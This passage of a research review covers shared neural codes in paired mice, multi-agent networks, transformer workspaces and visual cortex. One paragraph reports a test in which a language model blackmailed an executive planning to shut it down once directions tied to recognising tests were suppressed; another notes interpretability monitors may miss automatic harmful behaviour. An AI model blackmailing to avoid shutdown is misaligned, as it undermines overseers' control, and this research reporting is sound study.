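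The simplest explanation, which Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* also raises, is that both brains are reacting to the same sights and sounds. The mice might also have been making the same movements, so Zhang and colleagues tracked 75 features of their posture and movement. Only 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour was coordinated between partners, and even the coordinated behaviours usually differed, as when one mouse attacked and the other defended itself.

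The behaviour of both mice together accounted for about 28 per cent of the variance in the GABAergic shared subspace. About a fifth of this, or only about 6 per cent of the variance in the subspace, came from partner behaviour that was not coordinated with the mouse's own. The neurons therefore carried some information about the partner that the mouse's own movements cannot explain. Measured behaviour left most of the variance in the subspace unexplained. Some of this unexplained variance may reflect internal states such as arousal, which could rise in both animals during a fight. Pairs that attacked more did have a larger shared subspace.

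Zhang and colleagues also recorded some mice with two different partners. In the top shared dimension, the weights of a mouse's GABAergic neurons were more similar across the two encounters than expected by chance. At least part of the pattern therefore seems specific to the individual mouse, which uses some of the same neurons with different partners. The Senders and Receivers in the previous section, by contrast, had to develop their code together.

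### A chaser and an explorer

The artificial agents, a chaser and an explorer, moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. Each was a recurrent network of 256 neurons, and the two shared no parameters. At every step, each agent received its own position, as well as its partner's if the partner was within the 7-by-7 area of tiles around it. It then moved up, down, left or right.

Both agents could earn rewards by visiting new tiles, but the chaser's main goal was to collide with the explorer. The labels on the paper's task diagram suggest that a new tile earned the explorer 1 point and the chaser 0.1, while a collision earned the chaser 1 point and subtracted 1 from the explorer's score. Ten pairs trained for 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps each. The chasers learned to follow the explorers, whose rewards rose steeply at first and then fell as the chasers improved.

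For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs in a non-social version, with no special reward for collisions and no information about the partner's position. These agents explored but did not follow each other. The social pairs had significantly more shared dimensions, and the partners' activity was more strongly correlated along the top shared dimension. The non-social agents still had almost no shared dimensions when the experimenters let them see their partner within the same 7-by-7 area, or anywhere on the grid.

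This control shows that similar visual input is not enough to produce shared dimensions. But the non-social agents did not need their partner's position for their task, and a network that ignores an input will not have activity that tracks it. If they received the extra input only after training, they also could not have learned to use it. The comparison therefore shows that the partner has to matter to the task, but not that both agents have to respond to each other. A chaser that followed a randomly moving target would also have activity that tracked the target.

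The chaser and the explorer had opposed interests, so shared dimensions do not require cooperation. They also appeared in three other tasks:

- In a cooperative version on the same grid, both agents earned 1 point for interacting.
- In a coin-collecting game, an agent earned 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the partner's colour cost the partner 2 points.
- In a more complex environment, one agent gathered apples and acorns while the other tried to intercept it. These agents received images instead of coordinates.

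The same laboratory has since studied mice and artificial agents that learn to coordinate for shared rewards (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*).

### Removing the shared dimensions

Correlations cannot show whether the agents used the shared activity. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the top ten shared dimensions from the chaser. If *h* is the chaser's activity and the columns of *P* are the ten directions, the network chose its next move from

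$$h'=(I-PP^{\top})\,h$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. This sets the activity along the ten directions to zero and leaves the activity at right angles to them unchanged. The altered chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed farther away from it. In a control, the experimenters removed 25 random dimensions that contained about the same amount of variance but did not overlap with the shared ones. Social behaviour did not decline significantly.

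Researchers cannot yet do this experiment in mice, because it requires changing a precise combination of many neurons' activity. The result is good evidence that the chaser relied on the shared dimensions. But those dimensions are defined as the parts of the chaser's activity that covary with the explorer's, so they probably contain much of the chaser's information about the explorer's location. A chaser without that information would miss its target whether or not the explorer represented anything similar.

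Removing random dimensions is also a fairly weak control, because they may have had little influence on the chaser's moves. A stricter control would remove dimensions that affect movement just as strongly but carry no information about the partner. It would also help to check whether the altered chaser still explored new tiles normally, since a general loss of movement control would reduce collisions too.

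### A correlation without a common abstraction

A model of bats shows how little two brains need to have in common for their activity to covary. Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022), in *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, recorded from the frontal cortex of pairs of Egyptian fruit bats, then modelled the activity of each brain as a single number. Up to a choice of time units, the model is

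$$\frac{da_1}{dt}=-C_S\,a_1+C_I\,a_2+b_1,\qquad \frac{da_2}{dt}=-C_S\,a_2+C_I\,a_1+b_2$$

Here *a* is a bat's brain activity and *b* is the effect of its own behaviour. The constant *C_S* determines how quickly activity returns to its baseline. The constant *C_I* is the influence of the other bat's activity, which stands for everything a bat can perceive of its partner's behaviour.

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the average of the two activities decays at rate *C*ₛ − *C*ᵢ and their difference at rate *C*ₛ + *C*ᵢ. The bats' influence on each other therefore makes the average vary more widely and more slowly than the difference, as in the recordings. In a simplified version of the model, the ratio of the two variances is (*C*ₛ + *C*ᵢ)/(*C*ₛ − *C*ᵢ), which implies a correlation of *C*ᵢ/*C*ₛ between the brains. If *C*ᵢ is half of *C*ₛ, the average has three times the variance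 of the difference, and the correlation is 0.5.

This model reproduces two results that resemble the evidence from mice. The correlation between the bats' brain activity remained after the researchers removed the periods when both bats were doing the same thing. Each bat's activity also carried information about its partner's behaviour, even after the researchers accounted for the bat's own behaviour. But the model represents each brain with a single number, which could be little more than a level of arousal. Correlated activity and information about the partner are therefore possible without a detailed common representation, although the mouse recordings contained several shared dimensions.

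Some of the parallels between mice and artificial agents are also less surprising than they seem. In both, disrupting the correlations among neurons within each partner reduced the covariance in the top shared dimension. But neurons that all follow the same partner will usually correlate with one another, so almost any two systems that react to each other would give this result. Data from one brain area in one species and four simulated tasks are also too little to show that the researchers found a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information, as one of them suggested in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*.

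### The partner's behaviour as a common referent

Evidence that one partner represents the other's behaviour is more relevant to whether networks form shared abstractions. If the explorer's network represents its own move to the left and the chaser's network also represents that move, both networks represent the same event. *Interbrain cortical synchronization encodes multiple aspects of social interactions in monkey pairs* describes a similar situation, in which one monkey rode in a wheelchair while another watched. When the wheelchair moved, neurons in both monkeys' motor areas responded to the passenger's change in position.

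In the social chasers and explorers, a classifier could use one agent's activity to detect collisions and the partner's approach or escape. As training went on, the explorer's behaviour accounted for more of the activity that determined the chaser's moves. Chasers that represented the explorer's behaviour more strongly in this activity achieved more collisions, but chasers trained in the non-social environment showed no such relationship.

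However, the chaser represented the explorer's behaviour more strongly than the explorer represented the chaser's, even when Zhang and colleagues changed the rewards. Among the mice, too, the more aggressive partner represented the other more strongly. The explorer's movement is therefore the best candidate for a common referent in the artificial pairs, because the explorer has to produce it and the chaser has to predict it.

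Two partners can also represent the same kind of variable without representing the same thing. *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* reports that the medial prefrontal cortex of cooperating animals contained a map of the partner's position relative to the animal itself. If both animals have such a map, each map represents the position of a different animal.

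The first section's test for abstraction would be easy to run on the artificial agents. An experimenter could train a classifier to recognise the explorer's escapes in one half of the grid and test it in the other half, first using the chaser's activity and then using the explorer's.

### Partners that do not respond

With simpler agents, researchers can separate the effect of a responsive partner from the effect of seeing something move. In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) simulated pairs of circular robots that moved on an empty plane. Each emitted a sound of varying strength and heard the other's sound through two sensors. A network of two interconnected neurons linked each robot's sensors to its motors.

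The robots' networks did not learn during their lifetimes. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks whose activity had high entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable it was. The selection did not reward any particular movement, but in 100 runs the pairs consistently evolved coordinated movements towards and away from each other. Their networks' activity had higher entropy than that of robots evolved for high entropy without a partner.

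The mathematics of such small networks explains part of this difference. With constant input, the activity of two neurons can only settle at a fixed point or into a repeating cycle. Two interacting robots form a larger system, made up of both networks and the distance and angle between the robots. This system can behave in ways that never exactly repeat, and each network's activity then partly reflects the state of the whole system.

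When Candadai and colleagues disabled the sensors of robots that had evolved in pairs, the robots' entropy fell below that of robots evolved alone. Interaction had therefore produced networks that depended on a partner for their complexity, rather than networks that were more complex individually.

Any changing input could move a two-neuron network out of its fixed points and cycles, so Candadai and colleagues also tested robots with a "ghost", which replayed a partner's recorded movements without responding. In one pair, the two robots had entropies of 0.76 and 0.88 on a normalised scale. When a ghost replaced one of them, the other's entropy fell to 0.47. Entropy fell for most robots in this test. The result shows that a partner's responses can affect a network in ways that its movements alone do not. However, entropy does not measure what a network represents, and the researchers did not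 compare the partners' representations.

The same method could improve the experiment with the chaser and the explorer. A chaser would probably still follow a ghost explorer and covary in activity with the explorer's recorded activity from the original run. If the shared dimensions stayed just as strong, they would require only that one agent track the other, whereas a large drop would mean that they depend on each agent responding to the other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control for language models that exchange messages. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, they found that one model's activity predicted the other's less well when one of them only read the conversation.

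## Narrow channels and common workspaces

The chaser and the explorer could influence each other only through their movements, and the Sender could pass on only one symbol per round. Channels this narrow force a module to leave out most of its information. Some researchers expect such channels to produce shared abstractions, because a module that can send little should send only what matters to other modules, in a form they can read.

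The claim that a narrow channel carries abstract variables needs separate evidence from the claim that the modules connected to it use the same code for those variables. A message can express an abstract variable even if the sender and the receiver represent it quite differently.

### Scarce channels

Wentworth, in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, argues that information that travels far inside a network should match abstractions in the world. He presents the argument as an intuitive story and contrasts two kinds of system. In a family of 12 sharing a tiny house, everyone knows what everyone else is doing, and privacy takes effort. Among a few hundred fur trappers spread over half of Montana, privacy is automatic, and it is communication that takes effort. The argument supposes that brains and neural networks start out like the trappers, and it has four premises:

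1. An untrained network loses nearly all information on the way from one part to another. A long channel therefore forms only if training adjusts every piece along it.
2. Training makes channels about as small as the task allows.
3. Training favours a channel between two places where the network meets its environment, such as two pixels of an image, only if those parts of the environment carry information about each other.
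4. Distant parts of the environment share only abstract information. Two far corners of a photograph may both depend on whether it was taken at night, but not on the exact shape of one leaf.

If so, only information that distant parts of the world share would travel far inside the network. The converse need not hold, since the world may contain abstractions that the network never learns.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. If a random piece had a one-in-eight chance of passing on the right information, a channel of ten such pieces would arise by luck about once in a billion tries. Each extra piece makes an accidental channel eight times less likely, so long channels would exist only where training had strongly favoured them.

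Wentworth notes a possible exception to his argument, which is that two channels may depend on the same parameters, so that training for one also strengthens the other. For example, neurons might evolve because an animal needs to transmit one kind of signal, and might then carry other signals too. He suggested measuring how the strength of the intended channel changes with the strength of the unintended one, but had not worked out how.

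Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only a common referent. Two channels could both carry "night" in unrelated codes. Similarly, the natural latents discussed earlier guarantee a translation but not a simple one.

### Objections to the starting point

Commenters on the post mainly disputed the first premise. One pointed out that an untrained network need not lose any information. If all the layers have the same width, their weights form random square matrices, which are invertible with probability one. If the activation function is also invertible, anyone who knows the weights can recover the input exactly from the output. The commenter suggested that an untrained network lacks information in an easily usable form, and mutual information does not measure how usable information is.

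Wentworth largely agreed but suggested that mutual information might still work if the weights are treated as unknown. Suppose a network multiplies an input by a random weight, where each is either +1 or −1. The output then gives one bit of information about the input, but only to someone who knows the weight. Wentworth conceded that computing mutual information this way might be impractical in a real network.

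Another commenter predicted that an untrained transformer, the design behind most language models, would be more like the crowded house. They estimated the mutual information between activity in an untrained network the size of GPT-2 small and activity in the trained GPT-2, which stood in for knowledge of the environment. The estimate fell as they used more data but seemed to level off above zero, and they could not tell whether the remaining information was real or an approximation error.

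Wentworth replied that the important question was how the shared variation was distributed. If a few patterns dominate and the rest is independent noise, the network has a few channels that reach nearly everything. If there are many medium-sized patterns, it has many overlapping channels, as in the crowded house. The untrained network's activity had a few dominant patterns. But when the commenter calculated how activity in the last layer responds to small changes in the first, many of the singular values were close to the largest, and many others were near zero. These calculations covered only a couple of token positions, so they don't settle which case applies.

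The design of transformers also makes it doubtful that they contain long distances. In an untrained transformer, each position receives roughly an average of all the earlier positions. According to a further comment, training can bring any two inputs together by changing just two parameters. If so, there may be no long chain of pieces to adjust.

The second premise conflicts with Béna and Goodman's finding that well-connected modules exchanged much more information than their task required. Training keeps a channel small only if something limits or discourages extra information, such as a shortage of connections or a penalty on activity.

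Wentworth thought a network that starts out crowded might still come to reflect its environment. In such a network, a part that does the same job in many settings would take a lot of resources, so training would produce one only if similar events recurred in many contexts. This would be a different argument, based on repeated use rather than long distances.

### What a decision network drops between areas

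Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making*, studied a task that makes clear what information a later brain area needs. A monkey sees a red target and a green target, one on each side, and then a checkerboard of red and green squares. It has to touch the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the checkerboard's colour alone does not determine which way the monkey should reach. Once the monkey has chosen a direction, its movement no longer depends on the colour or the arrangement of the targets.

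A representation *Z* of the input *X* is sufficient for the correct response *Y* if it retains the information *X* carries about *Y*, so that *I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≈ *I*(*X*; *Y*), where *I* is mutual information. A sufficient representation is minimal if *I*(*Z*; *X*) is as small as possible. The information bottleneck principle defines the best representation as one that is both sufficient and minimal. In this task, such a representation contains only one bit, for the direction. Under the opposite principle, InfoMax, later areas keep as much information about the input as they can, perhaps to protect against damage or for use in other tasks.

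Kleinman and colleagues recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, which lies closer to the motor output. They also trained a recurrent network with three areas of 100 neurons each to perform the task. The network had about 10 per cent of the possible forward connections between neighbouring areas and about 5 per cent of the possible backward ones. The table gives the percentage of trials on which a classifier correctly identified each variable; guessing would give 50 per cent. The network's figures come from an earlier version of the study, *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

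| Variable | Monkey, prefrontal | Monkey, premotor | Network, area 1 | Network, area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 86 | 88 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Target arrangement | 59 | 52 | 99.0 | 54.3 |
| Colour | 57 | 51 | 93.4 | 51.1 |

The network's third area meets the first section's definition of an abstraction. A classifier reading its activity can tell left from right almost perfectly but cannot tell red from green, so a left reach must produce nearly the same activity whichever colour led to it. A classifier trained to read direction on red checkerboards would therefore also work on green ones.

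The case is weaker for the monkeys. Classifiers performed above the 99th percentile of shuffled data for colour in 19 per cent of premotor sessions and for target arrangement in 26 per cent. Chance alone would produce such results in about 1 per cent of sessions, so the premotor cortex probably retains some of this information. In its assessment of the revised study, the journal eLife called the evidence for the study's main interpretation "not complete".

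Because the network's weights are known, Kleinman and colleagues could trace how it lost the colour information. The connections within area 1 amplified this information, and the loss occurred between areas. The singular vectors of *W*, the matrix of weights from area 1 to area 2, are the directions of activity in area 1 that *W* transmits, ranked by strength. The activity representing the reach direction was aligned mostly with the top singular vector. The activity representing colour was aligned no better than a random direction. In a space of 80 excitatory neurons, a random direction has on average 1/80 of its squared length along any one vector.

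Training therefore gave the direction of the reach, but not colour, a strong route out of area 1. It did not block colour. The connections also did not simply transmit the largest signals. The two largest patterns in area 1's excitatory activity accounted for 97.7 per cent of its variance, while the two directions that *W* transmitted most strongly accounted for 40 per cent. Researchers have found similar selective channels, called communication subspaces, between visual areas of the cortex.

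The experiments that varied the number of connections test the bandwidth claim most directly, and their results were mixed. When any neuron could both excite and inhibit others, reducing the number of connections between areas lowered the colour information in the last area but never eliminated it. When each neuron could only excite or only inhibit, as in the brain, colour information fell to chance if no more than 2 to 5 per cent of the possible forward connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons were present. Both the capacity of a channel and the type of connection therefore matter.

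A narrow channel also did not make the areas at its ends alike, since area 1 carried all three variables and area 3 essentially one. In a model of two brain regions from *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum* (2026), a narrow, noisy channel likewise led the two modules to learn different roles. The cortex module sent a few control signals, and the module for the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, generated the activity that kept time. Altering the control signals changed the model's behaviour but preserved the sequence of activity in the striatum module.

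### Workspaces by design

Two modules can communicate in a private code, but a common code becomes more useful when many modules share a channel. Goyal and Bengio have argued similarly for an interlingua, a language that any module in a network can use to communicate with any other. Ten modules would need 90 translators if each pairing of sender and receiver had its own. With a common format, they would need only 20, ten to translate into it and ten to translate out of it.

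Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, describes a similar arrangement. It proposes that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Their results compete for a place in a limited-capacity workspace, which broadcasts whatever enters it to the other processors. According to the theory, the broadcast content is what a person is conscious of.

Goyal and colleagues built a workspace of this kind into neural networks in 2021. Each processing step has two stages. In the writing stage, every module *i* offers some content *v*ᵢ and a key *k*ᵢ that describes it. A slot in the workspace compares the keys with its own query *q* and accepts content only from the few modules with the highest scores:

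$$m=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Top-}k}a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{Top-}k}e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

If three modules score 2, 1 and 0 and only the top two may write, the slot contains 0.73 of the first module's content and 0.27 of the second's. In the broadcast stage, all modules read the updated slots and use them to update their states.

Adding several modules' outputs together in one slot encourages a common format, because a module reading the slot cannot easily separate contributions written in unrelated codes. But a common format is not guaranteed, since with enough slots each pair of modules could use its own slot as a private channel. A direct test would be to put one module's content where another module normally writes and check whether the modules that read it still use it correctly.

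Devillers and colleagues applied the idea to a vision module and a language module. Their workspace needed fewer matched pictures and texts than training on matched pairs alone, because it could also learn from unmatched material through cycle consistency. This requirement, which vec2vec also uses, is that translating an input into the other format and back should recover the original, and here the translation passes through the workspace. A few matched pairs then determine which of the consistent translations is correct.

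The four red and blue shapes from the first section show why so few pairs may be enough. They have eight equally consistent translations. Matching the red square with its counterpart leaves two of these, and matching the red circle as well leaves only the correct one, so the other two shapes need no labels. Real systems need many more pairs because pictures and texts are less regular.

### The residual stream

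Transformers have a common channel that nobody designed as a workspace. For every token, the network maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its own output to it:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream and *F* is everything layer ℓ computes from it, including what its attention heads bring in from earlier tokens. Each layer has its own parameters, so it counts as a module, and the stream connects it to every later layer.

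Layers that share a channel of this kind may still use different codes, because they could write in different directions. The logit lens, a common tool for studying language models, shows that the code changes with depth. It treats an intermediate layer's activity as if it were the final layer's and lists the words that this activity would make most likely. The lists make sense for the last few layers but become uninterpretable for earlier ones.

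Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool that corrects for the change. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in activity at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers every pair of token positions *t* and *t*′ where *t*′ is at or after *t*. Multiplying *J* by the matrix that converts final activity into word scores gives one direction per token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. Averaging separates what the model can generally put into words from what it is about to write in a particular text.

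Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of patterns that a small number of these directions can form. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space has meaningful content from just over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, and it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activity.

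### Swapping concepts in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues changed the activity to test whether the model uses the listed words, because a plausible list alone would not show that. Their main intervention swaps two concepts and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are at right angles, and the activity has 3 units along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant". After the swap, it has 0.5 along "spider" and 3 along "ant".

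The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing its internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither animal is named in the question or the answer. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the direction for "ant" simply containing a trace of "6".

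Different computations in a model should be able to use a common code, and Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same swap while asking different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that the lens does not match.

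They also tested whether these directions in particular are needed or whether any representation of the same concept would work as well. They measured the model's activity for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the intended result.

| Test | J-space part's share of variance | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder | Swapping the remainder, J-space held fixed |
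|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder has little effect, and the last column shows that most of that effect depends on later layers using the remainder to restore the concept to the J-space. In these tasks, the concept therefore affects the answer mainly through the J-space, although most of the activity related to the concept lies elsewhere.

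Gurnee and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that distribute this content. Single layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some of this difference probably comes from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effects on later layers. Disabling parts of the network gave better evidence. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in these layers that were best suited to relaying J-space content between tokens. When they disabled those heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept the experimenters had inserted fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

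### A hub across languages

According to the semantic hub hypothesis, a language model represents the same meaning in similar ways across languages, such as English and Chinese, and across other kinds of data, such as images. Wu and colleagues supported this hypothesis by showing that changing the shared representation in one kind of data predictably changed the model's output in another.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The model answered with the Chinese word for "big", but the J-lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the directions for these English words for those of "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

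So the layers that produced the Chinese answer could use a direction that the lens labels in English. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" here. But the lens has to label every direction with a token, and "big" may be the closest label for a concept that isn't specific to any language. This single example also does not show how often the model uses such a hub.

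### How much of the model uses the workspace

Many of the model's computations do not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the experimenters swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

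The model must therefore represent the language of the passage in at least two ways, and different parts of the model use different representations. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across enough layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The common code seems to serve computations that have to combine information in ways that depend on the question, while routine processing can use other formats.

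The comparison with the brain's workspace is also partial. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised modules, and information in a transformer moves forward through the layers instead of circulating. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models, but Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

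The J-space does not fit the bandwidth claim neatly. Its capacity is small, since only about six words were present at a time when the model read a list of unrelated words, but it occupies only a small part of the much wider residual stream. A shortage of room in that stream does not obviously explain why so few concepts are active or why they share a format. Gurnee and colleagues instead suggest that because a language model can act only by producing words, a format close to its vocabulary is useful to all its parts. They predict that models that can also generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. Training otherwise identical models with residual streams of different widths would test the effect of bandwidth directly.

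### Internal interfaces as a target for interpretability

If modules do share a format, researchers might learn more by deciphering it than by studying each module separately. Suppose one module sends messages that specify which of many actions another should take. The receiver must map each message to the same action every time, or the two cannot work together. If the actions consist of reusable parts, the messages may too. A researcher who worked out the rules for combining those parts could then read messages never seen before. Editing a message should also have more predictable effects than editing weights, because the receiver already responds to messages in that format.

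The country swaps fit this argument, since one edit had the expected effect on several questions. The J-lens has also revealed information missing from a model's answers. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. After Gurnee and colleagues removed a set of directions related to being tested, the model said the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

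The argument fails if every pair of modules has its own format, because each format would have to be deciphered separately. It is also weaker if a message's meaning depends heavily on context. The Sender's symbols, for example, appeared to compare two pictures, so a dictionary matching symbols to objects could not have explained them. Similarly, the J-lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model relates them. It also has no single direction for concepts that take more than one token to name, such as "prompt injection".

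An interface also reveals nothing about computations that bypass it. In one experiment, the model had to break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping the directions for numbers did not change the line breaks. When the experimenters asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. A harmful behaviour that had become as automatic as line breaking might leave no trace in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect one.

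## The visual system as a chain of coupled areas

The brain's visual areas are modules in the sense used so far, because neurons in each area connect mostly to one another. As far as anyone knows, the areas have no common channel like a transformer's residual stream. Each area depends on input from particular other areas, so we might expect neighbouring areas to share a code.

### From edges to objects

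Signals from the eyes enter the cortex mainly through the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. The ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), on the underside of the brain. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field that it responds to. The table gives rough figures for monkeys near the centre of gaze. For scale, a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees of the visual field.

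| Area | Typical preferred features | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Edges at a particular angle | Under 1 degree |
| V2 | Combinations of edges, textures | About 1 degree |
| V4 | Curves, colours, parts of shapes | A few degrees |
| IT | Objects, faces, body parts | Often 10 degrees or more |

According to the standard account, tolerance to position grows by pooling. Suppose three neurons each respond to a vertical edge, but at slightly different positions. A neuron that responds whenever any of the three is active detects the edge at all three positions, but its response doesn't indicate which one. Later neurons can combine several such signals into a more complex feature and pool again. Pooling over neurons that prefer different sizes likewise gives tolerance to size. A classifier trained on IT responses to recognise an object in one position often works in another, so IT's representation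 of objects is fairly abstract in the sense defined earlier.

*Four concurrent feedforward and feedback networks with different roles* describes dense connections in both directions between visual areas. Activity spreads through the visual cortex and beyond within 100 milliseconds of a stimulus appearing. A fast feedforward sweep comes first, followed by feedback from higher areas.

### The communication subspace

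*Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of what neighbouring areas share. The thesis version of this work, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recorded V1 and V2 simultaneously in three anaesthetised macaques while showing drifting striped patterns to the animals' open eyes. Each of eight stripe orientations appeared 400 times. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond windows and subtracted its average response to the same pattern at the same point in the presentation. This left only the fluctuations from one presentation to the next, so the two areas could not appear related merely because both responded to the stripes.

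They then used reduced-rank regression, which Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, define as a method for finding a low-dimensional linear map between many inputs and many outputs. If *X* is the table of V1 activity and *Y* the table of V2 activity, with one row per time window, the model is

$$Y\approx XB,\qquad B=UV^{\top}$$

where *U* and *V* have only *m* columns each. Every V2 neuron's predicted activity is then a mixture of the same *m* weighted sums of V1 activity. With 100 neurons in V1 and 22 in V2, an unrestricted *B* has 2,200 weights, while one with *m* = 2 needs only 244. The experimenters increased *m* until the restricted model predicted V2 as well as the unrestricted one.

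A small *m* means that much of V1's activity doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose V2 follows the sum of two V1 neurons' activity. If one neuron's activity rises by as much as the other's falls, the sum doesn't change, and the fluctuation stays private to V1. If the difference between the two neurons varies nine times as much as their sum, 90 per cent of the variation in V1 is private, and V2 follows only the other 10 per cent.

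For comparison, the researchers held back some V1 neurons, matched in number and firing rate to the V2 neurons, and predicted their activity from the remaining V1 neurons. The table gives the thesis's averages over 40 data sets.

| Measure | Other V1 neurons | V2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Variability predicted | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| V1 dimensions needed | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Dimensions of the predicted neurons' own activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |

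V1 activity therefore predicted V2 activity about as well as it predicted the activity of held-back V1 neurons, but through fewer dimensions. Low-dimensional activity in V2 cannot explain this, because V2 activity had more dimensions than that of the held-back V1 neurons. The result held when the researchers removed the three best-predicted neurons, and when they matched the overlap of the receptive fields. Semedo and colleagues call the few V1 dimensions that predict V2 a communication subspace.

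These were not the dimensions along which V1's activity varied most. Similarly, the connections in Kleinman and colleagues' decision network did not simply transmit the largest signals. Semedo also concludes that a physical bottleneck cannot explain the subspace. If so, V1 and V2 differ from the networks discussed earlier in which a shortage of connections caused the narrow sharing.

The figure of 2.2 probably undercounts the dimensions the two areas share. With only 100 presentations of each pattern, the method found one dimension for both V2 and the held-back V1 neurons, and the difference between them appeared and grew as the researchers added data. The comparison between areas is therefore more reliable than either number. In simulations, randomness in V2's spikes was enough to produce a similarly low share of predicted variability, and so was recording only a fraction of V1's neurons.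 This makes the low share in the real data less of a problem than it looks.

The fitted linear map shows that V1 and V2 have a common code, though only along a few directions. It is weaker evidence for a common referent, because the experiment removed the average response to the stripes, and the remaining fluctuations can pass between areas without representing anything in the world. However, the same dimensions also captured a significant part of the variation that the stimuli caused, so the channel probably carries visual information as well.

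A third area that drives both V1 and V2 could also produce shared fluctuations. Regression on activity from the same time window cannot rule this out or show which area influences the other. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the more cautious name "additive interaction subspaces" for the subspaces identified this way.

### Forward and feedback signals

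*Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* (Semedo, Jasper and colleagues, 2022) compared activity in V1 and V2 at different delays to separate feedforward from feedback interactions. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of V1 and V2 activity that correlate most strongly with each other. Partial least squares, the method applied to the pairs of mice, maximises covariance instead, so it favours weighted sums that vary a lot.

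Just after the stripes appeared, V1 activity correlated best with V2 activity about 3 milliseconds later, roughly the time a signal takes to travel directly between them. When the screen went blank, V2 tended to lead V1, by about 15 milliseconds in one example. The early peak in correlation, with V1 leading, disappeared when the researchers recorded from parts of V1 and V2 with different receptive fields. This would be expected if the peak reflected direct input from V1, because forward connections are spatially precise.

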